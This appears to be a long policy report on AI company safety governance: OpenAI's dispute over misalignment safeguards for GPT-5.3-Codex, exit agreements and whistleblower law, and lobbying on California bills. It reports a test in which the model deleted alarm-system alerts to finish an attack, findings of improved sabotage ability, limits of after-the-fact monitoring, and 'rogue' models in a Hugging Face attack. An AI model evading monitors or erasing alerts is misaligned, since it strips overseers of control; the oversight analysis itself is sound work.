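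If a model is rated High in cybersecurity, the 2025 framework requires OpenAI to tighten security, guard against misuse by customers and contribute to better cyberdefence. The dispute arose from a fourth requirement, for "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" (described in an appendix) "for large-scale internal deployment". The concern is that a model that is good at hacking and has aims of its own could disable the systems its developer uses to monitor it.

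In the system card, OpenAI described extensive protection against misuse, including refusal training, automated monitoring and identity checks for some users. It had much less protection against misalignment. It had been monitoring its own staff's use of Codex models for five months, but only after the fact, so the monitor could not stop a harmful action in progress. OpenAI conceded that this was not "adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks".

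OpenAI thought it had complied anyway. In a note at the end of the same passage, it said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It promised to make this more explicit in future versions.

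The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its framework and therefore California's SB 53. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the group also argued OpenAI could not show that the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks alone. The group thought that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. OpenAI replied that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" in indirect tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

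### Two readings of the clause

OpenAI's reading has some support in the text. The words "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" appear in the framework's description of the danger, in the column next to the disputed requirement. The requirements column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", which suggests that each safeguard addresses a risk described beside it. The reading also makes practical sense, since a model that loses track of its plan after a few steps is unlikely to sabotage a company.

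But the requirement itself has no such condition. It does contain another one, "for large-scale internal deployment", so its drafters could have added one about autonomy too. OpenAI's reading also makes the clause partly redundant, because a separate table in the framework already lists a misalignment safeguards report as a response to long-range autonomy in a model that is High in any tracked category. OpenAI could answer that the table lists this only as a "potential" response and that the cybersecurity clause makes it compulsory. Still, the early forum review described cybersecurity as the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment, without mentioning autonomy as a condition.

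According to Gallagher, Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, both concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. In *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, Mowshowitz also argued that, whatever the wording means, OpenAI should have assumed the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that level out, and it couldn't rule out long-range autonomy either.

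The appendix cited in the clause supports Mowshowitz on this point. It lists several ways to show that a misaligned model is safe enough, and for one of them it suggests long-range autonomy evaluations that "show the model cannot act autonomously". A lack of autonomy could therefore have satisfied the requirement, but only if OpenAI demonstrated it. In the system card, OpenAI admitted that it had no robust evaluations for long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a test of command-line tasks. Mowshowitz notes that the new model scored 77.3% on a version of that test, up from 64% for its predecessor.

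### How autonomous the model was

Other tests gave mixed results. In OpenAI's Cyber Range, a model has to plan and carry out a complete attack on a simulated network. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of 15 scenarios, while its predecessor passed 8. In one scenario, it had set off too many alarms to finish, so it found a key in a log, used it to enter the alarm system, deleted the alerts and completed the task. OpenAI said the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But a model passes a scenario if it succeeds once in 16 attempts, so the score shows whether the model can complete an attack, not how reliably it does so.

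The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, saw the model make progress on difficult hacking problems over tens of hours. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that the model was better at sabotage than earlier ones, though it rarely acted deceptively. Apollo warned that such gains weaken safety arguments based mainly on what a model can't do, and OpenAI's defence relied largely on such an argument.

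The best evidence for OpenAI came from Irregular, a security company that tested the model on multi-stage attacks and found that it completed none. According to Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, the model often made a plausible start but "consistently failed to maintain coherent reasoning across multiple stages". That weakness would probably make it bad at sabotage.

OpenAI's definitions of long-range autonomy and High cybersecurity capability also overlap. A model has long-range autonomy if it can carry out a High-level threat, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. A model can count as High in cybersecurity if it can automate attacks from start to finish, and OpenAI wrote that it could not rule this out for GPT-5.3-Codex. Autonomy may also require tricking people along the way, but the two abilities are so similar that OpenAI could hardly be unsure about one and confident about the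 other.

The phrase "read narrowly" therefore describes OpenAI's defence but is generous to its conduct. OpenAI can plausibly argue that the clause applied only to autonomous models, but its claim to have shown that GPT-5.3-Codex was not autonomous is much less convincing. If it had not shown this, the safeguards were required on either reading. OpenAI also had time to fix the wording, since it had predicted in the November 2025 system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that its models would reach High in cybersecurity "in the near future".

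### No known penalty, and a new legal document

The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No formal complaint or enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have become public since. Fifteen states demanded answers from OpenAI in August, but about the Hugging Face attack, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). California's lawsuit in November was also about that attack.

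Mowshowitz doubted that a fine would have mattered much, writing that he wouldn't have delayed the release by even a day to avoid paying a few million dollars. He also saw an awkward incentive, because OpenAI was in trouble partly for making a good commitment and being honest about what it had not done. A company with a vaguer framework and a less candid system card would have given critics less to criticize.

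On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. The document states that it, rather than the Preparedness Framework, is the company's framework under the California law. It repeats the High threshold for cybersecurity almost word for word, but has no equivalent of the disputed clause. In it, OpenAI promises "appropriate" safeguards and describes most of the risk levels for loss of control as "exploratory". It also covers manipulation, which OpenAI had removed from the Preparedness Framework a year earlier, in exploratory form.

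OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and goes beyond what the law requires. If so, the more demanding promises are now in the document with less legal force. According to Gallagher, Anthropic split its commitments in a similar way before SB 53 took effect. If the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex arose today, the state would have more trouble treating a breach of the clause as a breach of the law.

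### Astra and the unfinished rewrite

The July attack on Hugging Face revived the argument about autonomy. The models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased system, had reportedly operated on their own for days. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, asking "where are the safeguards now". The attack shows how soon OpenAI needed the protections it had considered unnecessary, but it doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy in February, because it involved later models.

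Several experts also told Nolan that the models seemed to have reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. Johnston thought so too, but he conceded that the threshold mentions flaws "of all severity levels" and that those used in the attack might not qualify. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about this. It later said it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High.

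On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, a forthcoming model that had played no part in the attack. It paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Whether this satisfied the promise to halt depends on the meaning of "specified". If the controls announced that day counted as the specification, the duty to halt ended almost immediately.

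OpenAI also began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent for misalignment, including during training, with a security response that could interrupt dangerous activity. In February, OpenAI's monitoring could only review what a model had already done. The company had adopted much stronger protection within six months of arguing that its framework did not call for it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes alignment tests and close monitoring as part of how the company handles internal use generally.

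The framework's text has changed more slowly. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 18 August 2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing a new version and that the new monitoring required about 20% more computing. In the 2025 version, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. On 1 September it designated Astra as Critical in *Path to Astra*, which still linked to the April 2025 announcement for the framework. It is unclear whether OpenAI has since finished the rewrite or added the autonomy condition that it said in February it had always intended.

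## Exit agreements and the freedom of former staff to speak

A company's staff often know that it has broken a safety promise before anyone else does, because they run the tests, read the internal warnings and see which safeguards are missing. The shortage of computing power on OpenAI's Superalignment team, for example, came to light only through people familiar with the team. They spoke anonymously, so the public could not question them. Former staff who speak under their own names are easier to believe, but until May 2024 OpenAI gave departing staff a strong financial reason to keep quiet.

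### OpenAI's exit papers

In the week that Sutskever and Leike resigned, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) described the agreement that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. It barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned. Five days later, Vox published a second article, based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents.

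The documents gave former employees 60 days to sign a "general release" or lose their vested units. A general release is normally a promise not to bring legal claims against the employer, so a new employee who noticed the term had little reason to worry about it. OpenAI's version added the lifelong ban on criticism, and in exchange the company offered only the equity the person already had.

A commenter in the forum thread *Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees* argued that this made the agreement unenforceable, because a company can't add surprise terms to a contract without giving something in return. The commenter had read only press reports, but a former employee got similar legal advice after signing. An unenforceable clause can still silence people who don't know it is unenforceable, and OpenAI gave departing staff little time to find out. In two cases that Vox reviewed,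 the papers expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week, a company representative repeated the deadline. The company told another, who wanted two more weeks, that not signing "could impact your equity".

One man refused the first agreement and sought legal advice. OpenAI then stopped mentioning cancellation and told him he could not take part in future tender offers unless he signed. Tender offers are occasions when a private company lets staff sell their shares for cash. OpenAI was not publicly traded, so someone excluded from these offers might wait years for another chance to sell.

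The incorporation documents of the company that held staff equity supported both threats. They gave OpenAI absolute discretion over who could sell at a tender offer, and allowed it to cut to zero the vested equity of anyone it dismissed. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

### What refusing could cost

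Suppose an engineer leaves OpenAI with 8,000 vested units last priced at $200 each, a stake of $1.6 million (the figures are invented). If she signs, she keeps the units and can sell some at the next tender offer. If she refuses and OpenAI cancels them, she loses all $1.6 million. If OpenAI only bars her from share sales, she still has $1.6 million on paper but can't turn it into cash. If the price then halves before she finds another way to sell, she will have lost $800,000, while a colleague who signed could have sold some units before the drop.

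The threat works even if the company never carries it out. If the engineer sees a one-in-ten chance of cancellation, refusing to sign costs her $160,000 on average, plus a lawyer's fee. In return she keeps the right to criticise OpenAI, which she may never want to use. Most people in her position would sign, and Vox found that most did.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign its exit agreement. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million.

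### Altman's apology

Altman apologised on 18 May 2024. He wrote that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. He also said the provision should never have been in any document, and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

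The leaked documents made both accounts harder to believe. Altman had signed the incorporation documents on 10 April 2023, and all three signatures on the page were his. Kwon had signed a separation letter that plainly stated the 60-day condition, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disparagement agreement. According to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*, the documents suggest that Altman did know.

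Altman's signature shows that he approved the text, but he may not have read every clause. Still, his explanation means that he overlooked terms giving the company power over much of its staff's pay, and OpenAI did not directly answer when Vox asked how the terms got into the documents. Kwon's position is weaker, because a plain condition in a letter is harder to miss than a clause in incorporation documents.

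The question came up again in April 2025, when twelve former employees asked to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI (Fortune, 2025). One of them, Todor Markov, declared that Altman had lied to employees about how much he knew of the exit agreements. This is one person's testimony, but Markov gave it to a court under his own name.

### What OpenAI released, and what stayed confidential

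On 23 May 2024, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not cancel any, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), the company also said it would drop the non-disparagement clause from its exit papers and release former staff from it "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the employee.

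Piper said in a forum discussion that the exception covered Sutskever and probably the leaders of Anthropic, several of whom had come from OpenAI. If so, some of the people who knew most about how OpenAI was run may have remained bound.

OpenAI was less definite about share sales. Vox wanted a commitment, but the company said only that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that "we don't expect that to change".

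Outsiders also had trouble telling whether the release had reached everyone, because people who were still bound couldn't say so. The forum post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* suggested that former staff who were free to speak should announce it, so that the silence of the others would suggest they were still bound. It raised particular concern about at least 12 former employees who worked on AI policy and six who worked on safety evaluations, since the public relied on them to judge companies like OpenAI.

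A former employee who had signed one of the agreements replied that people in such jobs avoid attacking companies anyway, because they don't want to look partisan. Even if so, the public can't tell professional restraint from a contractual duty unless the person discloses the contract. Piper was confident that OpenAI had released nearly everyone. About half a dozen people she had known before the memo had told her they were free, many others had confirmed it since, and nobody had told her otherwise.

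Former staff who replied to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* described release emails that differed in scope. In some, OpenAI said it did not intend to enforce the agreement at all. One person's email lifted only the bans on criticism and on recruiting colleagues, which seemed to leave in place the duty to keep the agreement secret. That person had to ask permission before telling anyone about the release. Another, who worked with METR, wondered whether an email could change a contract that required both sides to sign any amendment.

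Former employees were also still bound by ordinary confidentiality duties. After the memo, they could say that they distrusted OpenAI's leaders or that a published system card looked thin. But if they knew only from internal documents that the company had skipped an evaluation, they still couldn't reveal it. The METR commenter thought confidentiality did more than non-disparagement to suppress criticism. They also mentioned informal pressure, such as a company becoming less willing to collaborate or making life harder for the critic's former colleagues. The memo therefore did much more to let former staff give opinions than to let them provide the evidence needed to show that a company broke its framework.

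### Anthropic's agreements

Within weeks of the memo, Oliver Habryka wrote that Anthropic had also asked at least some staff to sign concealed non-disparagement agreements. Nanda confirmed in *Neel Nanda's Shortform* that he had signed one when he left in 2022 after six months' work. He published the wording, which differs from OpenAI's in several ways.

| | OpenAI's exit papers | Nanda's agreement with Anthropic |
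| --- | --- | --- |
| Offered for signing | Equity the person had already earned | A cash payment |
| Who could not criticise | The employee, and OpenAI too in some cases | Both sides |
| Secrecy | Covered the agreement's existence | Covered the agreement's existence |
| Legal advice | Seven days to sign in two known cases | Anthropic paid for an independent lawyer |

Nanda's agreement also allowed him to report crimes to the police and regulatory breaches to the authorities, and to make disclosures protected by British employment law. Few laws dealt with AI safety concerns in 2022, so these exceptions would have been little help in raising most of them. He could have refused to sign without losing anything he already owned, and he later thought he had undervalued his freedom to speak.

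Anthropic responded that it had never tied such agreements to vested equity. It acknowledged that it had routinely put non-disparagement terms in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States, and said this conflicted with its mission. It had begun removing them on 1 June, nine days after OpenAI's memo. It also said it would not enforce existing clauses against people who raised safety concerns, and that anyone who had signed one was free to say so. Nanda asked to be released from both the non-disparagement clause and the secrecy clause, and Anthropic agreed.

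The clause Nanda published clearly requires both sides to keep the agreement's existence confidential, so his case doesn't fit the part of Anthropic's explanation where the company regretted that some agreements had been unclear about whether people could mention them.

Anthropic has since written its promise about safety concerns into its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Version 3.4 also leaves people free to disclose that a non-disparagement clause exists, which can help others interpret a former employee's silence. Anthropic can still ask people not to criticise it on other subjects, and they must still protect confidential information.

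### Non-competes at Google DeepMind

Much less is public about exit terms at the other companies. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind used non-compete clauses to keep some of its staff in Britain from joining a rival for up to a year after they left, in some cases while still being paid. Google said it used the clauses selectively to protect its legitimate interests. California law voids most non-competes, so Google can't do the same to its staff there.

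A non-compete doesn't prohibit criticism, but it makes resigning in protest a bigger sacrifice, because a researcher who leaves over a safety dispute can't quickly move to a company they think behaves better. Even if they are paid throughout, a year away also leaves their knowledge dated in a field that changes from month to month.

### The securities complaint and the "Right to Warn"

In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about OpenAI's staff agreements. According to The Washington Post, they alleged that the agreements required employees to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to give up any reward for doing so. OpenAI said that its whistleblower policy protected the right to make such disclosures and that it had already changed its departure process.

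SEC rules prohibit companies from impeding reports of possible securities violations to the agency. In its first case under the rule, in 2015, the SEC fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 over the wording of a confidentiality statement, without evidence that the wording had stopped anyone from coming forward. OpenAI therefore could not defend its agreements simply by saying it had never enforced them. No penalty against OpenAI appears to have become public. The SEC rules also have a narrow purpose. They protect investors, and a company can skip a safety test without deceiving them.

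A month before the complaint, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo and Nanda, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They objected to broad confidentiality agreements and, as Sayidali and colleagues explain, to a gap in the law. Ordinary whistleblower statutes protect people who report illegal acts, but the risks that worried the signers were not yet illegal.

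The open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" asked companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements to prevent criticism over risks, and to let staff report concerns about risks anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. It also asked companies not to punish employees who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. This last request is the hardest for a company to accept, because an employee who wrongly decided that the channels had failed could reveal valuable secrets. Without it, though, a company could ignore an employee's warning and then punish them for going public. All the signers who worked at OpenAI at the time withheld their names.

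### Whistleblower protection in SB 53

California's SB 53 closed part of the gap. Since January 2026, it has banned developers from retaliating against employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the danger is not otherwise illegal. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law also protects employees who report that the developer has violated SB 53. In both cases, the employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that what they report is true. Developers may not use contracts or policies to prevent these reports.

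The protection covers employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". That would include a member of the team that tests models for biological dangers, but it might not include a product engineer who happens to find a missing safeguard. Contractors aren't covered. People working on the feedback platforms where Anthropic left its bioweapon filters off could have noticed the problem, but this part of the law would not have protected those who were contractors.

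Earlier drafts had included contractors and unpaid advisers. The definition doesn't mention former employees either, although OpenAI's exit papers bound them. Winshell reported that the late amendments narrowed eligibility and also weakened safeguards that critics had sought.

Employees who fall outside the definition have some protection under California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of suspected legal violations to the authorities. Because SB 53 makes large developers' frameworks binding, an engineer who reports a breach of one to the attorney general now has a better claim to that protection than in 2024. But someone worried about a risk the framework omits, or about a promise too vague to break, gains little from this change.

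Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally, and must send the person who reported a concern an update at least once a month. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

That rule would matter in a dispute like the one at OpenAI in January 2026. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the company fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to the issues she raised and attributed it to "sexual discrimination against a male employee", which she denies. The timing looks suspicious but could be a coincidence. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody could prove retaliation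 in such a case, and that colleagues still at the company will notice.

SB 53's special protection probably doesn't cover her complaint about child safety in a consumer product, because the law's definition centers on mass casualties and billion-dollar losses. The dispute also shows that dropping non-disparagement clauses has limits, since fear of losing their jobs can keep current employees quiet even without a contract.

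### Federal bills

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect more people. Senators from both parties, led by Republican Chuck Grassley, introduced it on 15 May 2025. It would cover reports of violations of federal law, security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology, and failures to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger. The last category resembles SB 53's but has no threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

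In *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Chuck Grassley's office said that the bill would protect both current and former employees, and that restrictive severance and confidentiality agreements discourage disclosures. Legisletter's *S. 1792* explains that staff could report concerns to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers. A worker who suffered retaliation could be reinstated and receive double the lost pay. For someone on $300,000 a year who spent 18 months out of work, that would be $900,000. This would hurt a start-up but matter little to a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so reinstatement may be the stronger part of the remedy.

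The bill went to the Senate's health, education, labor and pensions committee on the day it was introduced and had not moved by June 2026, despite support from outside groups. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* publicised a letter from 22 of these groups, including the National Whistleblower Center. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

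On 9 October 2026, three representatives proposed a newer House bill that would protect people who disclose wrongdoing at any current or former workplace under the FTC's jurisdiction, according to *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026), from Jan Schakowsky's office. They timed it for the release of a film about Frances Haugen, who leaked internal Facebook documents. The bill could suit voluntary safety commitments well, because an employee who knew that a published promise was false could report it to the FTC even if no AI statute required the promise, though the FTC would still have to decide to pursue the case.

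### Reporting inside the company

Most insiders raise concerns within their own company first. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a group that supports people who raise concerns at AI companies, cites SEC figures in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). In 75% of the successful SEC cases in 2021, the whistleblower had reported internally first, as had 95% of the people in the retaliation cases that the SEC documented.

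The two percentages describe different groups of whistleblowers, but as a rough guide they suggest that those who reported internally first were about six times as likely to suffer retaliation (95/75 divided by 5/25). Part of the gap arises simply because an employer can't retaliate against someone it doesn't know has gone to the SEC. That is also a reason for caution about internal channels, particularly in a small team, where a detailed complaint may identify its author.

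By December 2025, only OpenAI and Anthropic among six major AI companies had published their whistleblowing policies. Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and xAI had published nothing or only fragments. OpenAI released its policy in October 2024, after the scandal over its exit agreements. AIWI credited Anthropic with publishing its policy without such pressure, but noted that the policy covered only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Separate, unpublished policies covered other misconduct.

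Under that first version, staff could report anonymously through an outside company's software. Reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to Anthropic's president if they concerned that officer. On 24 March 2026, Anthropic published a revised version with more reporting channels and a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a violation. An employee who notices a missing test, for example, can now ask whether the policy required it without making an accusation.

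Version 3.4 of the scaling policy adds some checks on the people who receive reports. Staff must be able to choose a recipient who doesn't answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and a complaint about that officer must go to at least one board member. The board gets quarterly updates on all reports, including unsubstantiated ones. If Anthropic confirms a violation that involves a material safety risk, it must promptly tell the board, but it only "may" tell the public. An outside reviewer should also check about once a year whether the company followed the policy's main procedures.

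AIWI wants companies to publish how many reports they receive, how many are anonymous and how often retaliation follows. These figures would be hard to interpret on their own, since a year with no reports could mean that nothing went wrong or that nobody trusted the system. A high share of anonymous reports would at least suggest that staff were afraid to give their names.

The METR commenter favoured a scheme, proposed by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in which a company would mark certain public statements as open to challenge and employees could anonymously add caveats or contradictions that readers would see beside them. If OpenAI had marked its 20% computing pledge this way, members of the Superalignment team could have added that they weren't getting the chips. The company would need to confirm that each comment came from a real employee without learning which one, and to keep out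 details that would help a rival or a thief. The commenter thought the scheme would especially suit promises to pause at a given level of capability.

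## Lobbying on state bills: SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act

In 2024 and 2025, legislators in California and New York tried to write parts of the companies' safety policies into law. California's governor vetoed SB 1047. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act became law, but in weaker forms than their sponsors had sought. The companies had already promised much of what these bills required, so their lobbying is some evidence of how committed they were to those promises.

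### How a company lobbies on a bill

A company can write to legislators to support a bill, oppose it, or offer support if they amend it. Its lobbyists can meet the bill's author in private and suggest new wording. A trade association can object on behalf of many companies, so no company has to oppose a safety bill under its own name. Friendly politicians can intervene, including members of Congress, who have no vote on a state bill. If the bill passes, the company can ask the governor to veto it or to demand changes.

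Letters are the best record of companies' lobbying. California's committees list the groups that register a position on a bill and often print parts of their letters. Private suggestions are much less well documented. When San Francisco Public Press requested records on who had influenced SB 53, the Senate Rules Committee released an archive of letters to committees but no direct communications with the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener. It cited an exemption that allowed but did not require it to withhold them. The Legislature also doesn't publish online who changes a bill. Outsiders can therefore often show that a company wanted a change and that the change happened, but rarely that the company caused it.

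### What SB 1047 required

SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), the bill required developers, before training a model, to adopt a safety protocol, protect the model against theft and be able to shut it down. Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or enable critical harm, such as mass casualties, and could not release it if the risk was unreasonable. An outside auditor would check compliance, and a new state board would issue guidance.

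If a model caused harm or an imminent danger, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train it, and up to 30% for a repeat offence. For a model that took $200 million of computing power to train, the maximum penalties would be $20 million and $60 million. The bill also made the quality of a developer's protocol relevant to the developer's liability when other people used the model to do harm.

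*Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called SB 1047 the "bare minimum for effective regulation". Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have had to comply, wrote that California "should probably pass" it, according to a report reposted by iSideWith. More than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a public statement supporting it.

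### Anthropic's amendments

In a letter of 23 July 2024, Anthropic (2024) said it would support SB 1047 only if legislators made all the changes it listed. It wanted each company to write its own safety protocol, and the state to punish companies that published none or lied about theirs. If a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share liability.

The Assembly's appropriations committee amended SB 1047 in mid-August. On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had proposed.

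| Anthropic's request in July | The bill after the August amendments |
| --- | --- |
| Abolish the proposed Frontier Model Division | Abolished, but another state agency took over some of its powers |
| Limit enforcement before any harm to missing protocols, false statements and imminent catastrophes | Much narrower, but the attorney general could still ask a court to enforce the whole bill |
| Make the quality of the protocol count towards liability | Included |
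| Drop the duty on cloud companies to check who their customers are | Still there |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident, up from 72 hours | Still too short for Anthropic |
| Narrow the whistleblower protections and leave out contractors | Still too broad for Anthropic |

Anthropic now thought SB 1047's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but was "not certain of this", and it did not ask Newsom to sign. A governance specialist quoted in ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle* accused companies like Anthropic of playing a significant role in weakening the bill. Anthropic's letters support the accusation, since the company asked for less enforcement before harm occurs and got it. But Anthropic put its demands in writing, so its influence is easier to trace than that of companies that made theirs in private.

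Anthropic's request on whistleblowers is the hardest to reconcile with its other statements. The company wanted to protect only employees who reported false statements about a protocol or failures to follow it. The bill would then not have protected an employee who reported a serious danger that the protocol didn't cover. Anthropic made this request in the same month that it apologised for its own non-disparagement agreements. In their letters, Meta, Microsoft and Google said little about the whistleblower provisions, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024).

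### The opponents of SB 1047

OpenAI (2024) opposed SB 1047 on the same day that Anthropic gave the bill its qualified approval. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, argued that chemical, biological and nuclear risks were national security matters, that federal agencies had the expertise to handle them, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. Wiener answered that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This is nearly true, since Kwon objected to state agencies enforcing safety protocols but never argued that a particular duty was unworkable or went too far.

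Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, complained in a June letter that the bill required meeting "standards that don't exist" and imposed unrealistic duties on companies that publish their models openly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Google warned that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to Local News Matters. More than 130 start-up founders signed a letter with the incubator Y Combinator, arguing that the bill's vague language could "kill California tech".

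The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made the most detailed legal case against the bill in a letter of 2 August. It argued that the bill would reach start-ups despite the $100 million threshold, because the rules also covered modified copies of large models, regardless of how much the modification cost. It also objected that company officers would have to certify a model's possible harms under penalty of perjury, though nobody could state such risks precisely. Perjury requires wilful falsehood, as the firm conceded, so an honest mistake would not have been a crime. The firm also thought the bill was unconstitutional because it burdened interstate commerce.

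The August amendments dealt with the perjury complaint but didn't win over the critics. The trade association CCIA (2024) and its allies acknowledged the change but wrote that the bill still imposed "untenable liability risks". NetChoice (2024), another trade association, and its co-signers said no amendment could fix the bill's basic fault, that it regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. San Francisco Public Press reported that 165 companies and organisations in all registered opposition.

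### Eight members of Congress

On 15 August, eight California Democrats in the US House of Representatives, among them Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, urged Newsom to veto SB 1047 if it passed. They admitted that members of Congress rarely comment on state bills. Four days later, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) acknowledged the amendments but still asked the Assembly to reject the bill. They liked its whistleblower protections, but argued that researchers had not yet developed the tests and standards on which it depended, and that developers would stop publishing their models openly.

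Some of the politicians' arguments matched the industry's. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out on 2 August that Apple and Meta were withholding AI models from Europe because of its rules. Lofgren used Meta's decision in a letter of 7 August, published by House Science Committee Democrats, to warn that companies might withhold models from California. OpenAI quoted her warning two weeks later. This doesn't show that a company wrote Lofgren's letter, since Meta's decision was public and she and Eshoo had worked on AI policy for years. But companies could cite elected Democrats when making the same case to a Democratic governor.

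### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting, and he wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing.

Newsom's point about evidence was close to what Lofgren and Eshoo had argued. His veto gave the companies the result they wanted, but he rejected OpenAI's main argument, writing that a "California-only approach may well be warranted" if Congress did not act. His complaint about small models fits poorly with the law he signed a year later, which applies its main duties only to developers with large models and more than $500 million in annual revenue.

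### SB 53, from expert report to signature

After the veto, Newsom appointed a group of experts, who recommended on 17 June 2025 that the state "trust but verify" through published safety practices, incident reports, whistleblower protections and outside assessment. On 9 July, Senator Scott Wiener expanded SB 53 to follow much of this advice. His office described the new duties as writing the companies' voluntary commitments into law (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). A week later, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) proposed amendments to add yearly outside audits from 2030.

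Legislators weakened the bill on 29 August and again on 5 September. The table compares the bill after the July hearing with the final text. The last column lists people and groups who had publicly raised each issue, which doesn't prove that they caused the change.

| | July 2025 | Final text | Who had raised it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2030 | None | Andreessen Horowitz had objected to audits in SB 1047 |
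| Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million | Trade associations, which still found $1 million excessive |
| Protected whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees in certain safety roles | AI companies, according to a co-sponsor; Anthropic had wanted contractors out of SB 1047 |
| Theft of model weights | Always reportable | Reportable if it causes death or injury | Nobody has taken credit |
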